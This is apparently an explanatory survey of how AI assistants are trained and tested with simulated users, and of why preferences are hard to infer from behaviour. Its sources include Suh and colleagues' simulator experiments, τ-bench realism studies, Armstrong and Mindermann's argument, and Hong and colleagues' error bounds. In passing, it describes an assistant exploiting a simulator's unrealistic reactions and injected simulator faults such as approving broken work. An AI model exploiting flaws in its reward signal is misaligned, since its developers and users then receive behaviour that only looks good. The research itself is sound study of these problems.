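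The language models were better at finding the most common answer in classic economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger. Some scored higher than people on a test of how typical their answers were, because they kept giving the most common one. The decision models again came closer to matching the full range of human choices.

The most realistic data came from a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home. As the difference in pay changed, people shifted gradually from one job to the other. The leading decision models did the same, but the language models tended to switch all at once.

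This comparison left out the applicants' inattention. The original study had estimated that 25 to 30% of them chose at random, partly because some took the less flexible job even when it paid $5 less. Saxena and colleagues removed this effect from the human data before comparing it with the models, nearly all of which showed little or no inattention. A prediction of what real applicants will do has to include it. If 80% of attentive applicants prefer to work from home and 28% of all applicants choose at random, about 72% of applicants will choose that job. The right correction depends on the setting and can only be estimated from data collected there.

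Saxena and colleagues did not test whether decision models predict behaviour in new situations. The human data were public before developers trained the models, so the training data may have included the results. The spending and job data were all American. Saxena and colleagues cite a separate study that used an international survey of values and found that Jev, one of the four leading decision models, defaults to American values.

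## What happens when AI assistants are trained with simulated users?

When one language model plays the user while another trains as the assistant, the assistant learns from the simulator's errors too. A typical training run works as follows:

1. The simulator receives a goal, such as getting a text shortened, that the assistant can't see.
2. The two models exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit.
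3. A third language model, the judge, scores how well the assistant met the goal.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm compares the scores of several conversations with the same opening and makes the assistant's replies in the better ones more likely.

The probability of a whole conversation is

Π U(uₜ | hₜ) A(aₜ | hₜ, uₜ)

where uₜ is the user's message at turn t, aₜ is the assistant's reply and hₜ is everything before them. U is the simulator's policy and A is the assistant's. Training changes only A, but it raises the average score over conversations that U helps to produce. If U almost never sends an angry message, the assistant gets almost no practice in answering one.

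Suppose an assistant can answer a request immediately or ask a question first. Answering immediately earns 10 points if the request was complete and 2 if the user left something out, while asking first always earns 8. If simulated users write complete requests 90% of the time, answering immediately earns 9.2 on average, so the assistant learns never to ask. If real users write complete requests only 50% of the time, answering immediately earns them 6 on average, which is worse than asking. Asking is the better choice whenever fewer than 75% of requests are complete, so a simulator that put the share at 60% would still train the assistant to ask, even though it would also be wrong about real users.

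### The Overcooked experiments

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the problem using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn joint points for every soup they deliver. AI systems often learn games by playing against copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps, but in a cooperative game a partner's unexpected move can waste both players' work.

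The researchers recorded about 16 games between two people in each of five kitchens and trained a network on half of the games to copy human moves. They then trained an AI partner to play with this human model. Sixty people each played with either this partner or one of two others trained without human data. The partner trained with the human model scored higher than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. One agent trained only with itself had learned to use only the top pot. It waited for the person to deliver a soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

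The human model was crude, and using it sometimes hurt performance. Carroll and colleagues also gave it to a planning algorithm, which chose its moves as if the model were exactly right. The planner got stuck in loops when paired with a simulated partner built from the other half of the games.

They considered another explanation for their main result. The human model behaved more randomly than a self-trained agent, so its partner may simply have practised in a wider range of situations. Later work supports part of this idea. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately and saved beginner, average and expert versions of each. They then trained a new partner to play with the whole pool. In a study with 114 people, this partner scored higher than one trained with a human model, and people preferred it. The variety in skill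 mattered, since leaving out the beginners and average players cut deliveries with a simulated human from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

A partner can learn to work with people without human data if its training is varied enough. But every agent in that training pool had the same goal, a high score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who disliked onions and collected only tomatoes. A partner trained on a varied pool ignored the player's plan and helped make worthless soups of onions and tomatoes.

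### Training with a role-player or with real users' messages

Joseph Suh and colleagues tested how the choice of user simulator affects the training of AI assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulator. Three simulators were role-players, meaning a language model instructed to act like a user. The fourth was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of about 269,000 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

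The researchers then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. Each assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and other language models check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant whose reply meets more requirements wins the comparison.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained assistant |
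|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real first messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real first messages and varied personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real user messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding, probably because success in those subjects depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

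Suh and colleagues also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns. Participants chose the assistant trained with the simplest role-player over the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time over the untrained assistant and 57% of the time over the one trained with the role-player.

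Part of that gain may come from the opening messages. The simplest role-player invented its own, while conversations with the fine-tuned simulator began with real ones. On WildBench, giving the role-player real first messages closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two. The participants never tried an assistant trained with the better role-players, so their choices don't show how much of the gain came from real openings and how much from realistic replies later.

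Making the role-player larger did not help significantly. An assistant trained with a newer 32-billion-parameter role-player met 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original 14-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, though only the improvement at 32 billion was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without writing more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how real users write.

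They then paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100. The last row gives scores with a simulator fine-tuned on a separate set of WildChat conversations, most of them with newer versions of ChatGPT.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with simplest role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
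|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The gap between the two scores was almost 10 points when the fine-tuned simulator was the test user. With the simplest role-player, the scores were 88.5 and 88.7, so a developer who tested only with that one would have concluded that the choice of simulator made no difference.

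An assistant can also learn from real conversations without a simulator. Suh and colleagues gave an assistant the start of real conversations and rewarded only its next reply. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, practically the same as the 61.5% met by the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Training on single replies has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests one reply to a real conversation. In whole conversations with five different simulators, the simulator-trained assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Nobody compared the two assistants in conversations with real people, so it isn't clear how much simulation adds when a developer already has hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

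A later experiment found a much smaller benefit from fine-tuning the simulator. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, started every conversation with a real message and used the same outside judge for each simulator. Their assistant met 39.8% of the WildBench requirements after training with a role-player and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned simulator. When Suh and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with real opening messages, the figures were 37.8% and 42.9%. Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators and scored every reply instead of the whole conversation, either of which might explain the smaller benefit.

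Their own simulator privately rates each reply from 1 to 5 before it writes the next message. They added these ratings because users seldom say what they think of a reply. In the WildChat data, a language model classified 85% of users' reactions as neutral. Using the private ratings as the reward removed the need for a judge and cut the computation by more than half, and the assistant met 41.4% of the requirements. But on 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, the simulator's ratings correlated only 0.38 with the human ones. An assistant trained this way can therefore learn from wrong estimates of how satisfied people are, as well as wrong predictions of what they will say next.

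Even a simulator that learned from people can become less accurate as an assistant trains with it. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned how users respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As a new assistant changes, it may write replies unlike any those users saw, and then exploit the simulator's unrealistic reactions. The researchers suggest simulating only a few turns at a time from points in real conversations, or regularly collecting new human data with the updated assistant.

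### How closely simulated customers resemble real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people. It used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers had 451 people play the role across 165 tasks. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

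Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four compare behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer asks for or offers clarification, and reactions to errors. For each measured habit, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares their ratings of the agent afterwards.

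The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. DeepSeek did well on reactions to errors (87.6) but poorly on style (45.1). General ability did not predict the overall score well, since the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5 and the much more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

Most simulators were too cooperative. When asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the person needed eight. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators.

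Their ratings were also too positive. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with a range of two points, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic score was also a poor substitute for human judgment, since people considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful.

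Some unrealistic behaviour is built into the test. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the τ-bench customer is given a goal and stops only when it is met. An agent trained with such a customer would never lose one by being slow or irritating. Role-players in Suh and colleagues' experiments also almost never ended conversations, while the fine-tuned simulator usually ended them when the real user had.

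Better instructions did not easily solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, it became less polite but expressed uncertainty too often. On a sample of 50 tasks, its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Why fine-tuned simulators did well in one study and badly in the other

One of the simulators in the τ-bench study, UserLM-8B, was also trained on users' messages in WildChat. It scored 62.0, lower than 21 of the 27 general-purpose models. Yet in Suh and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on the same kind of data produced the best simulated user for training an assistant.

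The tasks probably explain much of this. A WildChat user asks for whatever they like, and the fine-tuned simulator works from a brief summary of the user's goal. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions and give the right names and order numbers at the right time. UserLM-8B sometimes even introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B and the other three specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following instructions, not to greater realism. Suh and colleagues had expected such difficulties and recommended collecting human conversations for each kind of task.

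UserLM-8B's separate scores fit this explanation. It scored only 50.8 for how it gave information, but 80.0 for how it reacted to errors, the third-highest of the 31 simulators. Open-ended conversations contain many examples of people responding to a bad answer, but few of customers giving account details. The reaction score is only approximate because it counts emotional or accusing words in every message, whether or not the agent has just made an error.

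Differences in model size matter less. Qwen2.5-7B, which is slightly smaller than UserLM-8B and was not fine-tuned on users, scored 7.5 points higher. In the training experiments, a fine-tuned simulator with 7 billion parameters was already a good partner.

The User-Sim Index may also be a poor guide to which simulators are useful. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different group, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent. The behavioural part of the index did not reliably detect any of them. Measures from three other studies detected five or six, and the group's own measures detected all ten, though the group had also designed the faults. These tests involved people building apps, games and documents with AI agents, so the index might do better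 on the customer service tasks it was designed for.

A simulator's resemblance to real users can be misleading even when researchers measure it correctly. One fault in Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' tests ended conversations before users could inspect the work and ask for corrections. The original simulator talked for longer than real users do, so the fault made the average length more realistic and raised some of the group's own scores. When the group compared six simulators, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.

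Suh and colleagues argue that developers should judge a simulator by how well the assistant trained with it works with people. They compared nine measures of how closely simulators resemble real users with the quality of the trained assistants. Similarity in meaning, message length and when the user ended the conversation roughly tracked quality, but similarity in word length and capitalisation did not. The Overcooked pool supports their argument even more clearly, because it included beginners that moved at random and still produced a better partner than a model of real players did.

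The fine-tuned simulator may have helped because it was realistic or because it was varied. Adding personas to the role-player made it more varied without any new human data, but the resulting assistant was not significantly better than the one trained without them. There were only five personas, including the default, so a much wider range might have worked better.

Realism matters more when a developer uses the simulator to measure an agent's performance. A difficult simulated customer may provide useful practice, but it will make the agent's success rate look too low. A simulator can also match the agent's average success rate with people even though the agent fails on different tasks. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore compares outcomes one conversation at a time, using 483 recorded conversations between people and τ-bench agents. It also checks whether the user, the agent or the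 environment caused each failure.

Both kinds of test still depend on real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

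## Why can a model predict people well and still mistake what they want?

Researchers can measure a simulator's errors by comparing its predicted choices with real people's answers. They can't check a reward function this way, because preferences show only through what people do and say, and the same behaviour usually fits more than one preference.

In the running example, 44% of people accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. They do so because they dislike losses 1.2 times as much as they like equal gains, which makes the gamble worth −$5 to them. But people who care only about expected money would accept just as often if they mistakenly gave losses 1.2 times their proper weight. For any even gamble with a possible win of W and a possible loss of L, the choices of both groups follow

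P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.5W − 1.2 × 0.5L)/20))

The formula doesn't show whether the 1.2 reflects what people want or how they decide, but good advice depends on which it is. If losses really hurt more, people should decline the gamble. If the extra weight is a mistake, the gamble is worth +$5 to them and they should accept. An AI assistant that decides for them on the wrong assumption costs each person the equivalent of $5 in either case.

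More data can rule out some explanations. People who think they have a 55% chance of losing would also value this gamble at about −$5, but only 27% of them would choose an even chance of $400 or nothing over a certain $200, compared with 50% of people who merely give losses extra weight. But choices between gambles can't show whether people really dislike losses that much or give them the same extra weight by mistake, because both explanations always predict the same choices.

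### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy a planner. It includes all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, a pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour when

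p(R) = π

The observer in their argument already knows the whole policy π, so further observation can't help. The observer still can't rule out any reward function, because we can pair each one with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

The table applies the idea to the gamble. Every row predicts that 44% of people will accept.

| Planner | Reward function | Advice that follows |
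|---|---|---|
| Weighs outcomes correctly | Losses count 1.2 times as much as gains | Decline |
| Gives losses 1.2 times their proper weight | Expected money | Accept |
| Favours whichever option is worth less | Gains are bad and losses are good | Accept, and look for bigger losses |
| Ignores rewards and accepts 44% of the time | Nothing matters | None |
| Favours whichever option is worth more | Doing what one tends to do anyway | Carry on as before |

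*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a formula for the last row. The reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.82 for accepting and −0.58 for declining. With a temperature of 1, the Boltzmann formula then gives a probability of accepting of exactly 44%. This method can fit any behaviour perfectly without showing anything about what people want.

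Economists usually exclude such solutions by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation. For example, they might assume that a reader who stops reading a serialised novel gets zero from then on. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The model may also mispredict behaviour once the environment changes.

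Observing people in several environments can help reveal what they want if we already know how they decide. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant, provided the agent chooses as the model assumes. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is harder because how the agent decides is also unknown.

### Does simplicity pick out the true pair?

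Some of the explanations in the table are absurd, and scientists normally reject absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so every compatible pair contains a recipe for the policy. No pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
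2. Some absurd pairs add almost nothing to the policy. "Follow π and want nothing" is only slightly longer than a program for π. So is "get one point for doing what π does, and maximise points". These pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a few extra symbols. What a person really wants and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
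4. The true pair is probably much more complex than the policy, because it also specifies which behaviour is mistaken and by how much.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the last step with the example of anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To explain fully what those people wanted, we would need to know how much of each price was due to the digits, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule without success.

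The first three steps have proofs, given some assumptions about the programming language. The fourth is a conjecture, and the case against simplicity depends heavily on it. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by representing their real desires and habits of thought. "Follow π and want nothing" would then have to include that program, and would be slightly longer than the true description. Showing that human values are complicated doesn't rule this out, because human behaviour is complicated too.

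A better argument for the fourth step is that the true pair contains extra information about how large a person's mistake is in every situation. Describing those mistakes makes the program longer unless they can be calculated from the policy in a simple way. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is some evidence that none exists.

The reversed pair is a problem even if the fourth step is false. A standard way to favour simpler programs is to halve a program's probability for each extra bit of length. If reversal took ten extra bits, the true pair would be about 1,000 times as likely as the reversed one. But in a language where "choose the lowest" is as short as "choose the highest", reversal might add no bits.

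The whole argument depends on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore consider only languages in which short programs can apply a planner, reverse a sign and turn a policy into a reward function. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this restriction seems fair, because a programmer would already have to know what people want in order to design a language that writes the true pair as "0".

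They also consider measures that count running time. These may not penalise a planner that gets a point for doing what π does. Such a planner would normally have to run π once for every available action, but if it can read the reward function's code, it could recognise what the code does and run π just once. The planner that ignores rewards takes about as long as π itself.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since some of the absurd pairs have a trivial planner and others have a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude those pairs, but not a mixture that uses one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann say there is no reason to expect the true pair to be simpler than such a mixture, though they don't prove that the mixture would be simpler.

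Later researchers have largely accepted the conclusion. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the result to help explain why methods that use only behaviour must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

### Good predictions from wrong explanations

Real observers know much less than the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and their mistakes are more ordinary. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a system trained only to predict actions can easily be wrong about the hidden variables behind them, such as beliefs, plans and preferences.

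One cause is missing information about what a person knows, as with the traveller who went to a closed cafe. A patient who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Forgetting causes similar confusion, because someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it could look like someone who enjoys resetting passwords.

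It can be unclear what counts as a person's action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which an attacker strikes a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. A system that learns from the video has to decide whether the pilot's blow was a deliberate action that reveals something about the pilot's values. If it uses a ready-made program to label actions, it adopts that program's answer. It can't learn a better one from the video because the mental process that led to the blow isn't visible. A system can also be wrong about which actions were possible. If it wrongly assumes that someone could have done something, it may conclude that they strongly preferred not to.

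Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last. One model assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the finished paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she did the work, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a cost today feels much larger than the same cost tomorrow. It never assigned a high probability to the paper being worth so little to her.

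Long-term plans are especially hard to infer. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys the task predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that identifies the goal could predict all 100, but if it gets two days wrong for unrelated reasons, it scores 98 and looks worse.

The available data make this harder because they are often short records of many people. An online service may record a student reading course notes for months but not the exam or the job that followed. Different individual decisions can also produce the same change in a group. If a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points between two polls of different people, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% left.

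Closer observation might reveal the real goal, since people who study for an exam probably read differently from people who read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans agree, but they don't think the right explanation will necessarily predict better. For example, language models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted the next word better than models built around grammatical structure.

Many of these errors would eventually lead to wrong predictions about behaviour. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the model in which the woman enjoys boring tasks would wrongly predict that she would ignore it. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue to smoke even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or convinced that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide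 range of hypothetical situations, yet most people would hesitate to accept it. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would not infer his true values even from an infinite series of random hypothetical scenarios.

### Why accuracy is the wrong target

AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

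Christiano explains that accuracy is the right target for copying people but not for improving on their decisions. A perfect simulator of the people in the gamble example accepts the gamble 44% of the time, and an assistant that copied it would do the same on their behalf. To give better advice, the assistant needs to know which part of their behaviour is a mistake. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair". He doubts that writing this model would be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

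Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people are approximately rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Choosing a route is a good example. Rawat and Rust report that a reward model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Christiano expects the approach to work for driving between two places, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

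Economists and computer scientists still have few solutions to this problem a decade after the first work on it. Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from limited ability or false beliefs.

Training language models on human comparisons raises the same difficulty. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the comparisons identify only those differences, and only for the kinds of answers people compared. The resulting assistant may be useful, but developers need further assumptions to treat the learned reward as a measure of people's welfare.

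### Where the missing information could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree with each other. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. In the gamble example, a single assumption about whether the extra weight on losses is a mistake would be enough.

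People have far too many biases for anyone to label them all, but labelling a few might help a lot. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a system learns from some examples of biases and preferences, then uses what it has learned to interpret psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about their motives. This assumes that beliefs, biases and preferences are distinct enough for a few examples to separate them. If they aren't, the system may treat a psychology paper as more human behaviour to predict, and making the system more intelligent won't help.

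Another option is to assume the reward and infer the rest. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which researchers gave the server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on what players could believe, the researchers could infer the servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affected their chances, but few goals outside sport are as clear as winning a game.

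Asking people what they want does not remove the problem, because speech is also behaviour. When someone says "I worry too much about losing", a listener has to decide whether she is honest and knows her own mind before using the remark to interpret the gamble. A reader's comment on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, and the difference may expose a bias. This works only if the same preferences lie behind both actions and statements, and the biases in each differ.

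Steinhardt and Evans mention the related idea that choices made after long thought, expert advice or a trial period are closer to a person's true values. Researchers could explain the arithmetic of the gamble, let people play it many times without stakes and then ask again. If most people still declined, it would be more plausible that losses really hurt them more. But this assumes that reflection corrects mistakes without changing values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some people changed their minds about a rational-choice puzzle after hearing an argument for one answer, so what people conclude on reflection may depend on which arguments they hear.

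Evidence from inside the brain could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a full house who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the winning hand. These goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

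The program would help only if its parts had reliable labels. In a follow-up post, Armstrong notes that someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" on two parts of a program without changing how it runs. He suggests narrowing the possibilities with further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. One commenter objects that preferences may not be part of the program at all, but only a way for onlookers to interpret it.

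Another commenter is more hopeful, because an AI system might find it useful to separate goals from tactics for the same reason people do. When hockey teams change ends, for example, the new pattern of play is easier to explain if each team's goal is described separately from its tactics. Armstrong replies that this is worth testing.

All of these proposals assume that biases and preferences can be separated in principle. Armstrong suggests that some can't, because the brain may use the same machinery for both. He considers anchoring very similar in form to a taste, since in both cases some feature of the situation changes how much a person will pay. Most people would call it a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of a random number, but not to pay more because it tastes better, and that distinction comes from a judgment about which influences should count.

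The same applies to losses. If the dread of losing $100 is a real and unpleasant experience, people who decline the gamble to avoid that dread aren't making a mistake. This view assumes that feelings count as part of what people want even when they would rather not have them. Dread and misjudgment could also both play a part. If losses really matter to people 1.1 times as much as equal gains, and misjudgment raises the ratio in their choices to 1.2, the gamble is worth exactly $0 to them, and neither accepting nor declining is better.

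## How far can a small error in the human model distort the inferred preferences?

Inferring preferences requires an assumption about how people decide, but that assumption may only need to be roughly right. More research on human decisions will help if inferred preferences improve steadily as human models do, but if a tiny error in the model can ruin the result, no realistic amount of research will be enough, because nobody will ever have a perfect model. Two groups have studied this mathematically and seem to disagree. Hong and colleagues are optimistic that better models will lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate conclude that even a very small error can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

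### An error placed where it does the most damage

Hong and colleagues study a learner that knows the form of a person's reward function and estimates its parameters θ by maximum likelihood. Their first result applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and to any assumed human model and set of observed actions. It shows that there is always a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, in every situation and for every reward function, but whose inferred θ has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

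The proof constructs this person from the data:

1. Fit the assumed model to the observed actions. This gives the learner's estimate, θ̂.
2. Choose true parameters θ* that are far from θ̂.
3. Imagine someone who behaves exactly as the model predicts unless her true parameters are θ*. In that case, she favours a tiny range of actions around each observed one, which makes the observed actions her most likely ones.
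4. Narrow these ranges until the KL divergence falls below the chosen limit.

The learner's estimate is still θ̂, because it depends only on the data and the assumed model.

In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and θ describes a person's preferences. Low actions are the most rewarding if θ is near 0, and high actions if θ is near 1. The person's θ is almost 0, but she is a billion times as likely as the Boltzmann model predicts to choose an action in a tiny range next to 1. If that range is a trillionth of the whole, she chooses from it about 6 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence between her behaviour and the model is only about 0.01. Yet a learner that assumes the model and sees one action, at 1, infers that θ is about 1.

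Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions in the data. The data also have to be unrepresentative of her. If a learner saw a few thousand of her choices, almost all of them would be ordinary.

### When inferences improve with the model

Their second result is more hopeful. If D is the average KL divergence between the person's policy and the model, over the situations the person actually gets into, then

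E|θ̂ − θ*|² ≤ (2/c) × D

Halving the divergence halves this limit on the expected squared error. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. The likelihood therefore has a single peak with a minimum sharpness.

With unlimited data, the argument takes only a few lines. Let L(θ) be the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to the person's real actions. As in White's result on misspecified models, L(θ) is a constant plus D(θ), the divergence between the person's policy and the model's policy for θ. The learner chooses the θ̂ with the lowest L. Because of the minimum curvature,

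(c/2)|θ* − θ̂|² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̂) = D(θ*) − D(θ̂) ≤ D(θ*)

The last step holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Multiplying by 2/c gives the bound.

Suppose cycling is worth θ = 1 point more than the bus to a commuter. A Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1 predicts that she cycles on 73% of days, but she cycles on only two thirds of them, which gives a KL divergence of 0.01. The learner infers a difference of 0.69, an error of 0.31. If θ must lie between −3 and 3, then c is 0.045 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.67. If θ can lie between −10 and 10, c falls to 0.000045 and the bound allows an error of up to 21, which is more than the width of the range. c falls because people with very strong preferences nearly always make the same choice, so their behaviour reveals little about how strong those preferences are.

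Hong and colleagues argue that log-concavity is natural for many policies. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make her choose vanilla. But they also found a simple exception on a grid of nine squares, where moving up from the centre is best only if θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who moves up could have a low θ or a high one, and a small error in the model could shift the estimate from one to the other. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

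They also calculated how much divergence two common biases can cause. One is myopia, in which a person plans with a discount factor γ* that is lower than the model's γ. The other is a false belief about dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead to different outcomes. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, and to overestimate their control over chance events. The limits are

Myopia: D ≤ 2|A|R |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

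False beliefs: D ≤ 2|A|R Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest total gap between the believed and true probabilities of any action's outcomes. Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit for myopia is a divergence of 500, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

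### Tests with simulated and real players

Hong and colleagues therefore also measured the errors directly. In three small gridworlds, a player could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid lava on the way. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner assumed that the player was noisily optimal and inferred which of 64 candidate values between 1 and 4 the goal had.

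Some simulated players underestimated the chance of slipping and took dangerous routes to the goal. Others were myopic and settled for the waypoint. The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence between player and model, and small divergences led only to small errors. The divergence predicted this error better than the size of the bias did. In one gridworld, the error rose unusually fast as players became more wrong about the chance of slipping, but the divergence also rose unusually fast.

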